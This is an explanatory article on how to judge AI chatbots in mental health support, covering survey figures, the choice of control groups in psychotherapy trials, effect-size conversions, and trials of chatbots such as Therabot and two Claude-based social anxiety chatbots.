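# What AI assistants should be compared with in mental health conversations

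## What does it mean to compare an AI assistant with a baseline?

Many people now talk about depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts with AI assistants, general-purpose conversational programs such as ChatGPT or Claude. Others use therapy chatbots, which are designed to provide psychological treatment or support. Some of these chatbots follow a fixed script, while others use the same generative technology as the assistants. Whether any of these programs helps or harms its users depends on the baseline, meaning what the program's performance is compared with.

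A "good" AI answer to a person in distress could mean one as good as an answer from a therapist, a friend, or a volunteer on a crisis line (a telephone, text or chat service for people in acute distress). It could also mean only that the answer leaves the person better off than no answer would. The same program can meet the lowest of these standards and fail the highest, so it can look helpful in one article and dangerous in another.

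Many people use AI for mental health support, though estimates depend on whom the surveyors count. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, it was one in five. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports higher figures from another study, with nearly a third using AI for this purpose overall and almost half among people in severe distress. But that study counted only adults who already use generative AI, and it included coping advice and other help with mental health. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so Pew's one in ten is roughly one in five chatbot users.

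The Washington Times (2026) reported RAND Corporation research finding that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to about 1.2 million people a week.

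Public opinion is hard to interpret because pollsters tend to ask whether chatbots help or harm without naming an alternative. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% think the reverse. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of adults under 30 see more harm than help for loneliness, although this age group is the most likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. These findings may be consistent, since someone can believe that a chatbot is worse than a friend and still use it when no friend is available.

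### Three kinds of comparison

Much of the confusion comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is causal, namely whether people fared better than they would have without the AI. The baseline is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers approximate it with a second group of people. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial in which one group used a therapy chatbot based on solution-focused brief therapy, another used ChatGPT, and a third received no intervention. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both AI groups compared with the third. The therapy chatbot therefore had two baselines, and doing better than no intervention does not show that it did better than ChatGPT.

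In a quality comparison, evaluators judge whether an AI's reply or session is as good as a clinician's. They typically collect responses to the same message from an AI and from professionals, then rate both. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, a questionnaire study of a treatment that gets people back into rewarding activities, is one such comparison. These ratings don't measure what happens to the user afterwards, so a warm, thorough reply can be rated higher than a clinician's without helping the user. The comparison may also be with a clinician the user could never have seen.

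An absolute comparison measures the AI against a fixed standard, regardless of how well humans meet it. OpenAI worked with clinicians on written guides to desired and undesired behaviour, then tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated evaluation scored the new GPT-5 model at 91% compliant and the previous one at 77%. OpenAI published no human score on the same conversations, so we can't tell whether a therapist or a crisis counsellor would have done better or worse. The score also doesn't imply that 9% of ordinary replies fail, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty. The standard is also somewhat imprecise, since clinicians who judged model replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

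Psychotherapy has long had fixed standards, such as the fidelity scales experts use to score whether a therapist delivered the parts of a treatment as intended. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* applies this approach to a chatbot, on the reasoning that fluent therapeutic language does not prove that any therapy took place. Such a scale could also support a quality comparison, but only once someone scores human therapists on the same cases.

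An AI can do well on one of the three comparisons and badly on another. Its replies may be clearly worse than a clinician's but still leave users better off than they would have been alone. Its replies may be as good as clinicians' replies, but both may omit something a fixed standard requires, such as asking directly about suicide. Or it may meet every written requirement without changing how people feel a month later. A high compliance score is therefore not evidence that users recovered, and an average improvement in a trial is little evidence of how the program treats the rare user in immediate danger.

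### How a trial isolates an effect

The causal question requires the most elaborate methods. People who sign up for a therapy chatbot when they feel terrible will often feel better six weeks later whatever they do. Many depressive episodes lift without treatment, and people who join at a low point are likely to be nearer their own average at the next measurement, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* includes an estimate by Cuijpers and colleagues that nearly a third of the observed change in depression is due to spontaneous remission. Attributing the whole before-and-after change to the program would therefore overstate its effect.

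A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in severity, motivation, income and everything else, including factors nobody measured. If they differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment is the likely reason. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide to reporting such trials, says that well-designed and properly executed trials provide the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare.

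The control condition is whatever participants receive if they don't get the treatment. Most of the difficulties with chatbot trials arise because a trial measures the difference between treatment and control, not the effect of the treatment by itself.

Because studies use different questionnaires, researchers usually express the gap as an effect size, written d. They divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

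d = (average improvement with treatment − average improvement with control) ÷ standard deviation

A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's conventional benchmarks, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Campbell applies these benchmarks to chatbots in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. They don't account for what the control group received.

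Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, so a trial should also report a confidence interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes the 95% interval as the range of effect sizes more compatible with the data than those outside it, if the statistical assumptions hold. Across many valid studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people read statistics, finds that this mistake is still common. The interval also does not account for a badly chosen control group.

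### What the control group receives

In a no-treatment control, participants only complete the assessments. In a waiting-list control, they do the same, but researchers promise to treat them after the study ends. *Effectiveness of psychotherapeutic, pharmacological, and combined treatments for chronic depression* separates the two, which is useful because a person promised help may put off looking for it elsewhere. Both conditions account for natural recovery, regression to the mean and the effect of repeated measurement, but neither accounts for hope. Lutz, Offidani and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, point out that a waiting group does not share the treated group's expectation of benefit, which can exaggerate the treatment's effect.

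In a care-as-usual comparison, the control group can use whatever care is ordinarily available. That might be weekly psychotherapy, a prescription from a family doctor, or close to nothing. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024), in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, note that usual care varies between patients, practitioners, sites and countries, and over time, and that its content and quality influence the effect size. Some researchers leave it unrestricted so that the trial resembles everyday practice. Others fix its content in advance so that readers know what the treatment was compared with. One term that Turner and colleagues collected, "inadequate care", refers to the inferior services that uninsured or underserved patients get. A program could outperform those services without being very effective.

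If one adult in ten already turns to chatbots for emotional support, some people in a care-as-usual group are probably talking to ChatGPT during the trial, so the trial partly compares AI with AI. The checklist from Hopewell and colleagues includes reporting what other care each group received. This would reveal the problem, but only if researchers think to ask about chatbots.

A sham control resembles the treatment in attention, time and appearance but lacks its supposed active part. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper from the US medical regulator, describes a control that matches the device in every aspect except the specific therapeutic element. This is straightforward for a pill, but it is hard to say which part of a conversation is inert. About half of the 14 trials of treatment software that Lutz and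 colleagues reviewed used some form of sham: general wellbeing tips, fake but plausible exercises, or the educational material without the skills training. Regular, structured, pleasant activity may relieve depression too, so a convincing sham can itself be a weak treatment.

Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy*, proposes a control chatbot that converses but omits the therapeutic mechanisms. This would be a good test of whether the techniques matter. But if most of the benefit comes from putting one's troubles into words, people can do that with the control chatbot too, and the trial will show almost no effect for a program that does help people.

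An active control is another treatment with a known effect, such as a course of therapy with a trained clinician. People who ask whether AI can replace therapists have this comparison in mind, but only one of the 14 trials had an active control, and its main result came from the comparison with care as usual. Showing that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one requires a non-inferiority trial, which usually needs more participants.

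### One result, five headlines

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers randomly assign people with depression to six groups of 100. After eight weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire have fallen by 6 points in the group that used an AI. The standard deviation is 6 points.

| Comparison group | Fall in its score | Advantage of the AI, in points (95% interval) | Effect size | Possible headline |
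|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) | 0.67 | "AI brings marked relief from depression" |
| No treatment | 3 | 3.0 (1.3 to 4.7) | 0.50 | "AI is better than nothing" |
| Care as usual | 4 | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) | 0.33 | "AI has a slight edge over ordinary care" |
| Sham | 4.5 | 1.5 (−0.2 to 3.2) | 0.25 | "AI therapy may be mostly placebo" |
| Therapist | 7 | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) | −0.17 | "AI falls short of human therapists" |

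The AI and its users are the same in every row. A company that published only its own users' improvement, with no control group, could divide 6 by 6 and advertise an effect of 1.0, larger than any in the table.

The intervals matter as much as the averages. The therapist interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 2.7 points, more than a third of what the therapists achieved, so the trial doesn't establish that the AI and a therapist are equally effective. Nor does the sham comparison establish that the AI's techniques do nothing, since the results are also compatible with an advantage of 3 points. With 1,000 people in each group and the same averages, both intervals would exclude zero.

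Real trials seldom have six groups, so the results come from separate studies, and people compare the effect sizes as if the control groups had been the same. Campbell notes that a therapy chatbot's effect size is larger than a typical figure for antidepressants, but the chatbot was compared with a waiting list and the antidepressants with placebo pills. Kabrel objects to similarly inferring from a large effect size that AI therapy is comparable to human therapy, and asks for trials that compare the two directly. In the invented example, the therapists' effect size against the sham is (7 − 4.5) ÷ 6, or 0.42, while the AI's against the waiting list is 0.67. The AI looks much better when these two figures are compared, although the therapists' patients improved more.

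## How much does the control group change the result of a psychotherapy trial?

Psychotherapy researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials for depression in which people delivered the treatment or supported patients through it. The control groups received anything from nothing to medication, so we can estimate how much the choice of control matters. Across 333 trials with 41,480 participants, therapy had an average effect size of g = 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against care as usual. The gap of 0.32 is about as large as the entire advantage of antidepressants over placebo pills (roughly 0.30). *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials* (Mohr, Spring and colleagues, 2009) warned that results can depend as much on the control condition as on the treatment, which somewhat exaggerates the effect for depression.

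### Comparing control groups that were never in the same trial

The most direct way to compare control conditions would be to randomly assign people to a waiting list, no treatment or a sham treatment. Such trials are rare, so researchers use network meta-analysis, which compares two conditions through a third that both have been tested against.

The outcome is usually response, meaning that a person's depression score falls by at least half. The odds of response are the number of people who respond divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Suppose some trials compare cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, with a waiting list, and others compare it with no treatment. Researchers pool each set of trials to get an odds ratio, then divide one ratio by the other. The odds for CBT cancel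 out, leaving an estimate of how no treatment compares with a waiting list. If trials have also compared those two directly, researchers check that the direct and indirect estimates agree and combine them, giving more weight to the more precise one.

In one such network, CBT had an odds ratio of 4.59 against a waiting list and 2.46 against no treatment. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.87, so the odds of response were nearly twice as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. But this only cancels out the effect of CBT if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result. If the no-treatment trials recruited people who had less to gain from therapy, it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the control condition.

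Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, applied this method to 49 trials with 2,730 participants. The Mental Elf's *It’s all in the control group*, a summary of their work, gives the odds ratios for CBT:

- 6.26 against a waiting list (95% interval 3.90 to 10.1)
- 2.36 against no treatment (1.31 to 4.26)
- 1.65 against a psychological placebo, a type of sham control (0.76 to 3.13)

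The same therapy therefore looked very effective compared with one control condition and possibly useless compared with another. The odds of response were 2.9 times as high (1.3 to 5.7) for people who received no treatment, and expected none later, as for people on a waiting list. Furukawa and colleagues suggested that a waiting list might be a nocebo, the opposite of a placebo, and leave people worse off than doing nothing. But their evidence was weak, because only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias and the differences were no longer significant once they tried to adjust for publication bias.

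*Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) compared control conditions again, using 123 trials with 12,596 participants. Every other control condition did better than the waiting list, with odds ratios of 1.93 for no treatment (1.30 to 2.86), 2.03 for a psychological placebo (1.21 to 3.39) and 2.66 for a placebo pill (1.45 to 4.89). In the 333 trials above, about 16 in 100 people on waiting lists responded. Starting from that figure, the odds ratios imply that about 27 in 100 would respond with no treatment, 28 with a psychological placebo and 34 with a placebo pill.

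The larger network made the estimate for no treatment smaller and more precise, but the estimate was still indirect. Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, and their table contains no trial that directly compared a waiting list with no treatment.

The implied 27 in 100 is also suspicious, because only about 19 in 100 people responded to care as usual in the 333 trials. Together, these figures would mean that depressed people do better with no treatment than with ordinary care. More likely, the people in the no-treatment trials were different.

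Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *Is psychotherapy effective?*, found that the 2014 network had only six no-treatment trials, none of which had enrolled people seeking treatment for depression. The participants were college students selected for the study or members of the public whom researchers had found by screening. One trial supplied more than half the participants in these comparisons, and its treatments beat no treatment by only 0.17 standard deviations. People who never asked for therapy may benefit little from it, which would make no treatment look relatively effective in the network. This objection may not apply to the larger network, but it is a good reason not to treat the nocebo effect as established.

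### What was in "care as usual"?

The evidence is stronger for the gap between waiting lists and care as usual. It still comes mostly from comparing different trials, since only three of the 333 had both kinds of control group. The trials with waiting lists more often tested guided self-help and more often recruited from the general public, but the gap remained after statistical adjustment for these differences. It also remained among trials with a low risk of bias, and after a correction for publication bias.

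About three-quarters of the gap arises because people on waiting lists improve less than people receiving care as usual. Control groups improved by 0.37 standard deviations from start to finish on waiting lists and 0.64 in care as usual, while therapy groups improved by 1.52 in the waiting-list trials and 1.44 in the care-as-usual trials. Response rates, however, differed more between the therapy groups (42% in the waiting-list trials and 36% in the care-as-usual trials) than between the control groups (16% and 19%). The difference in response between therapy groups was significant only after adjustment. Some of the gap may therefore come from the patients or the treatments.

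"Care as usual" means different things in different trials. *Care-as-usual control groups across different settings in randomized trials on psychotherapy* (2021) sorted 140 trials with 15,419 patients by the setting of the care. It found no significant difference between the categories, with effects ranging from 0.43 against care in general practice to 0.73 where "usual care" meant no treatment. The categories may still differ, because the range of 0.30 is as wide as the gap between waiting lists and care as usual, and results varied so much within each category that even a real difference would be hard to detect. The effect of therapy differed more clearly by country, averaging 0.52 in Western countries and between 0.84 and 1.28 elsewhere, perhaps because the ordinary care available to the control groups differed.

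Setting is a poor guide to what care patients received. In *Intensity of Treatment as Usual and Its Impact on the Effects*, Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues (2022) assessed that care more directly by scoring the control groups of 89 trials on six criteria, such as whether everyone got some treatment for depression, whether mental health professionals provided it, and whether patients had a minimum dose. Two-thirds of the control groups met none of the criteria. Therapy had an effect of 0.32 against care as usual that met at least one criterion, 0.63 against care as usual that met none, and 0.68 against a waiting list. A therapy that beats "care as usual" in a trial may therefore have beaten something little better than a waiting list.

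These figures call for caution for two reasons. The researchers counted a criterion as unmet when a trial report didn't mention it, so their low-intensity group mixes trials with poor care and trials with poor reporting. They also decided to compare trials that met no criteria with trials that met at least one after seeing the data. Their preregistered analysis, which used a graded score, found an effect in the same direction, but it only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

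An earlier review by Mohr and colleagues, published in 2014, covered 125 trials. According to *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, therapy had its largest effects against waiting lists and care as usual, moderate effects against no treatment and placebos, and its smallest effects against active controls. This order seems to contradict the result from the 333 trials, but the two are compatible if care as usual in the 125 trials often amounted to very little.

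### Why do people on waiting lists improve less?

The simplest explanation for the gap between waiting lists and care as usual is that care helps. People in a care-as-usual group may get antidepressants or even psychotherapy, while people on a waiting list often get neither. This difference could explain the gap even if waiting does no harm. The 2022 analysis fits this explanation well, since the gap nearly disappeared when usual care was minimal.

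But waiting may do some harm too, if people who expect therapy later put off helping themselves now. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* (Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge, 2013) tested this idea with 185 problem drinkers. Everyone received the same personalised feedback about their drinking. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that this feedback was the treatment. They told the others that they were on a waiting list, would get the treatment in four weeks, and could have some information in the meantime.

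Four weeks later, 28% of those who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, against 14% of those who thought they were waiting. However, the researchers added this outcome after the study had finished, and the groups did not differ overall on the three planned outcomes. Among people who had already begun to act on their drinking, those who believed they had been treated went from about 33 drinks a week to 15, while those who believed they were waiting went from 36 to 21. Among people less ready to change, this belief made almost no difference.

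This is the best evidence that waiting can interrupt change, but it is not very strong because it comes from a small exploratory study of alcohol, not depression. Even the waiting drinkers who were most ready to change cut down a lot, so "interrupt" may be too strong a word. The design also can't show which group the labels affected. The promise of later treatment may have held the waiting group back, or the word "intervention" may have encouraged the other group to read their feedback more carefully.

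Disappointment is another possible explanation. Participants in a psychotherapy trial always know whether they got the therapy, and *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* (Enck and Zipfel, 2019) notes that people assigned to a control group may be disappointed and are more likely to drop out. They might also rate their own symptoms more harshly, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is. This could inflate the results of almost any psychotherapy trial, but it doesn't easily explain why waiting lists do worse than care as usual, since people on a waiting list will eventually get the therapy and so should be less disappointed. Munder and colleagues (2018) found little evidence that people on waiting lists become demoralised, and cite an estimate that they improve by about 0.40 standard deviations while they wait.

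Interviewers who don't know which group a patient is in could help to separate a change in mood from a change in self-rating, but only partly, because they still depend on what patients tell them. In the large network, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues found some association between whether assessors were blinded and the size of the effect, but the interval just included zero.

Publication bias could also produce the gap. A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, the small trials that get published will tend to overstate the benefit. Small trials showed larger effects in both networks. In the 2014 network, this was most noticeable in comparisons of CBT with a waiting list. If waiting-list trials are published more selectively, the control condition might explain none of the gap.

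Publication bias is hard to rule out. One common correction for it plots each trial's effect against its imprecision and extrapolates to an imaginary trial with no sampling error. When Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) applied this correction to the data from the 2022 intensity analysis, the average effect of therapy fell from 0.72 to −0.07, which, taken literally, would mean that psychotherapy does nothing. But the correction assumes that small and large trials differ only in what gets published, and they may also differ in their patients, treatments and control groups. Replication Index then narrowed the data to a more uniform set of Western trials and accounted for country, type of therapy and type of control. The link between imprecision and effect size fell by half and was no longer significant. Effects were still 0.23 larger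 in trials with waiting-list controls than in trials with care-as-usual controls.

So part of what looks like publication bias is probably a real difference between kinds of trial, but it's unclear how large a part. To get a more uniform set of trials, Replication Index removed several with extreme results, the least precise ones and every one with a negative effect. Removing negative results is risky here because the test is meant to detect whether negative results are missing. The remaining link also fell only slightly short of significance, so the analysis doesn't rule out substantial bias.

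Publication bias and measured differences between trials don't appear to account for the whole gap between waiting lists and care as usual, and most of that gap comes from the control groups. The data can't show whether those groups differ because usual care helps or because waiting does harm. Testing that directly would require assigning depressed people who want help to either a waiting list or no treatment, which raises ethical problems. Giving people identical materials under two labels, as Cunningham and colleagues did, would be a more acceptable way to find out.

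### Why a psychological placebo is hard to build

A sham control should avoid these problems, because everyone in the trial gets something that looks like treatment. Furukawa and colleagues counted a condition as a psychological placebo only if the trial's researchers considered it inactive but presented it to participants as potentially active. It also had to match the therapy in the number and length of sessions and the therapists' qualifications.

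Such close matching cancels out the effects of attention and hope, as a placebo pill does, but these may account for much of psychotherapy's benefit. Enck and Zipfel describe an experiment in which acupuncturists giving sham treatment for irritable bowel syndrome added 20 minutes of scripted, attentive conversation. The response to the sham doubled on most measures. An acupuncture trial has to control for that conversation, but in a psychotherapy trial it looks a lot like the treatment itself.

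Enck and Zipfel also cite the psychologist Michael Lambert's well-known breakdown of the improvement seen in psychotherapy. Lambert attributes 40% to factors outside therapy, such as natural recovery, 15% to the expectation of improvement, 30% to features that all therapies share, such as empathy and trust, and 15% to the techniques of the particular therapy. Enck and Zipfel admit that figures like these rest on anything from meta-analyses to guesses. If they are roughly right, therapy accounts for 60% of the improvement, and a sham that perfectly matched the expectation and the shared features would reproduce 45 of those 60 points. A therapy with a true effect of 0.8 against no treatment would then show an effect of only 0.2 against the sham. That result would fairly measure the techniques but greatly understate the benefit of seeing a therapist instead of getting no treatment.

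A less convincing sham has the opposite problem. If the therapist has to avoid saying anything useful, the therapist knows it and patients may notice. In the 125 trials that Mohr and colleagues reviewed in 2014, treatment effects were significantly smaller when the control condition had a written manual, trained and supervised therapists, and checks that they delivered it as planned.

Researchers disagree about which conversations count as placebos. Supportive therapy, in which the therapist mostly listens and encourages, is one of the seven treatments in *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, and it did better than a waiting list. Other researchers have used a version of it much like a placebo, to estimate how much of therapy's benefit comes from nonspecific factors.

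This may help to explain an odd result in the 2021 network, where psychological placebos did hardly better than no treatment, with an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.64 to 1.89). Many of the shams may have been unconvincing, or the no-treatment trials may have enrolled unusual people. Those explanations seem more likely than therapist attention having no effect, which the acupuncture experiment makes hard to believe.

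### The case for waiting lists

There are still serious arguments for using waiting lists, and Munder and colleagues made the most interesting one in 2018. The dispute about psychotherapy that the psychologist Hans Eysenck started in 1952 was over whether patients recover any faster than people who get no treatment. Munder and colleagues argue that a waiting list is the right comparison for that question if the people on it don't look for help elsewhere, because they are then untreated. Comparing therapy with care as usual answers a different question, since in some trials that care included antidepressants or supportive psychotherapy from experienced therapists. Munder and colleagues add that waiting lists could make therapy look less effective than it is, because the prospect of good treatment may lift the spirits of the people waiting.

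People without therapy usually haven't been told to wait for it. They can see a doctor, confide in a sister or buy a self-help book, and some will do so because nobody has promised them anything better. If the promise of therapy discourages people on a waiting list from seeking other help, their results are a poor estimate of how people would do without therapy.

A waiting list makes recruitment easier and lets researchers test a treatment while eventually offering it to everyone. *A comprehensive diagnostic service to clarify intervention needs*, the protocol for a trial with employees whose health limits their work, predicts that the promise of later access will make companies and staff more willing to take part. *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial of the Men in Mind training*, a plan to test a course for mental health practitioners, gives a similar reason and adds that people may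 drop out if they have to complete an alternative programme that doesn't interest them. These advantages matter, particularly for a small team with a new treatment. But the ethical argument that everyone eventually gets the treatment is weaker if waiting delays recovery in the people who are readiest to change.

Michopoulos and colleagues propose a sensible compromise, which is to allow weak controls only in the early phases of testing and use stronger ones in confirmatory studies. Because a waiting list is the easiest control to beat, researchers can drop treatments that fail against it before spending much money, and test the rest against stronger controls.

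### How much should an effect shrink?

Several of these analyses measured therapy against more than one control condition, so it is possible to work out a rough conversion. The two networks reported odds ratios. To put them on the same scale as the others, the table uses a standard approximation:

d ≈ (√3 ÷ π) × ln(odds ratio) ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

For example, the odds ratio of 4.59 for CBT against a waiting list becomes 0.55 × 1.52, or 0.84.

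| Data | Against a waiting list | Against care as usual | Against a sham or placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 trials of therapy with human support | 0.95 | 0.63 | not measured |
| *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* | 0.62 to 0.92 | 0.29 to 0.59 | similar to care as usual |
| Munder and colleagues, 2018 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.43 (mixed controls, including placebos) |
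| Munder and colleagues, 2022 | 0.68 | 0.63 if minimal, 0.32 if more intensive | not measured |
| Furukawa and colleagues (converted) | 1.01 | not measured | 0.28 |
| Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (converted) | 0.84 | not measured | 0.44 psychological, 0.29 pill |

Comparing a therapy with care as usual instead of a waiting list typically reduces its measured effect by about 0.3 standard deviations. The reduction can be close to zero if usual care amounts to very little, and nearer 0.4 if it is good. Using a psychological placebo instead of a waiting list reduces the effect by about 0.3 to 0.4 in most of the data. The much larger drop in the 2014 network comes from the smallest and least reliable set of trials.

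An effect of 0.8 against a waiting list should therefore become about 0.5 against care as usual, and 0.4 to 0.5 against a sham. This corrects only for the control group, and publication bias and poorly conducted trials can inflate an effect further. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes an analysis of 325 comparisons in which the average effect fell from 0.63 to 0.31 after the researchers excluded waiting-list comparisons and trials with some risk of bias, and adjusted for publication bias.

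When a treatment's effect against a waiting list is small, its estimated effect against care as usual depends on whether one subtracts a fixed amount or a percentage. Subtracting a fixed amount makes more sense, because most of the difference between the two effects comes from how much the control group improves, which shouldn't depend on how good the treatment is. An effect of 0.3 would then disappear. Subtracting a third to a half, which fits the larger effects in the table about equally well, would leave 0.15 to 0.2. The table has no effects that small, so it doesn't show which method is right.

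Individual trials will also depart from any such rule. After Replication Index accounted for country, therapy and control condition, the true effects still ranged about 0.25 on either side of the average. The figures also come mainly from therapy with a human involved. The 333 trials excluded programs without any human support. The 2022 analysis included 29 trials of self-guided internet therapy, and the intensity of usual care still mattered after it adjusted for whether treatment was online or face-to-face. For a chatbot trial, the conversion is a reasonable first guess. If the chatbot's advantage over a waiting list is only 0.3, the conversion gives an estimate between no benefit and a small benefit over usual care.

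## What have chatbot trials found, and what were the chatbots compared with?

Chatbots, like psychotherapy, tend to look best in the studies with the weakest comparisons. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of programs for young people looking for help, includes a study with no control group in which depression improved by 1.53 standard deviations among users of a mindfulness chatbot. A pilot trial in the same review found an advantage of 0.98 over a waiting list, and a trial that gave its control group a self-help e-book found 0.44. The programs and participants also differed, so the control condition may not explain the whole drop. Still, a ranking of these chatbots by effect size could easily reflect differences between the study designs rather than between the chatbots.

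### Therabot

The best-known result comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The reported effect sizes after four and eight weeks were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms.

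Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reported a 51% reduction in symptoms among users with depression instead of an effect size. That figure is the change within the Therabot group, whereas the effect sizes subtract the waiting group's improvement. By the rough conversion from psychotherapy trials, an effect size of 0.85 to 0.90 against a waiting list would be about 0.55 to 0.6 against care as usual, which would still be a good result.

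In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the study's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, says the results are comparable to those of people with access to the best outpatient cognitive therapy. Nobody in the trial received outpatient therapy, so Jacobson is comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies. The comparison has some support, since psychotherapy for depression has an average effect size of 0.95 against a waiting list, and Therabot comes close to that against the same kind of control. But the comparison holds only if Therabot's volunteers were much like the patients in those older trials, and one trial of 210 people by the program's own developers is limited evidence for it.

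The trial tested Therabot together with clinicians who monitored its replies. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four people assigned to Therabot, although some people may have needed several. A company that released the same program without the staff could not rely on the trial's safety record. The comparison with the waiting list doesn't help with the safety question either, because people on the list had no Therabot conversations for staff to monitor.

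### When the waiting list improves too

In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) tested two therapy chatbots for social anxiety in Sweden, both built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One used CBT, and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which helps people notice the feelings they avoid and the patterns they repeat in relationships. The researchers randomly assigned 34 adults to each chatbot and 34 to a waiting list. Four weeks later, they compared the groups' scores on a social anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 68.

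Social anxiety fell by 0.79 standard deviations in the psychodynamic group, 0.72 in the CBT group and 0.54 on the waiting list. Neither chatbot did significantly better than the waiting list, though without a control group their results would have looked good. The groups differed even less in the proportion of people whose scores fell by at least 30%, which was 41% and 38% with the chatbots and 35% on the waiting list.

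Hlynsson and colleagues reported advantages over the waiting list of 0.43 for the psychodynamic chatbot and 0.18 for the CBT one. They compared final scores, and the first figure is larger partly because the psychodynamic group happened to start about two points lower than the waiting list. If we compare improvements instead, the advantages are about 0.25 (0.79 minus 0.54) and 0.18.

Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that people improved so much while waiting because of the weekly questionnaires. Someone who reports every week how much they avoid parties may start to notice the avoidance and occasionally go to one. The prospect of a novel AI treatment may also have helped. They admit that this is speculative, and regression to the mean probably explains some of the improvement. The improvement wasn't extremely unusual, since waiting groups in depression trials improve by nearly 0.4, but it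 is hard to reconcile with the idea that waiting lists generally hinder improvement.

One month after treatment, the chatbots looked better. The psychodynamic chatbot's advantage was 0.65, which was significant, and the CBT chatbot's was 0.51, which was not. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the effect of filling in questionnaires wears off while the skills people learn from therapy last. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. The psychodynamic figure again includes the head start, and falls to about 0.46 without it. By the one-month follow-up, 41% of the psychodynamic group and 32% of the CBT group had stopped answering, against 9% of the waiting list. If the people who left were the ones the chatbot wasn't helping, the results would overstate its effect. The researchers also had not publicly registered an analysis plan before they collected the data.

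The trial was also too small to show that the chatbots don't work. With 34 people in each group, it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.7 or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.25 would take about 250 people per group. The 95% interval for the psychodynamic chatbot at the end of treatment ran from 2 points worse than waiting to nearly 13 points better.

Of the 45 chatbot users in the trial who completed a questionnaire on negative effects, 76% reported at least one, most often that unpleasant memories had resurfaced. Hlynsson and colleagues give no such figure for the waiting list, so there is no baseline for comparison. Most of the users who reported a negative effect blamed the treatment, but people are not very good at knowing how they would have felt without it.

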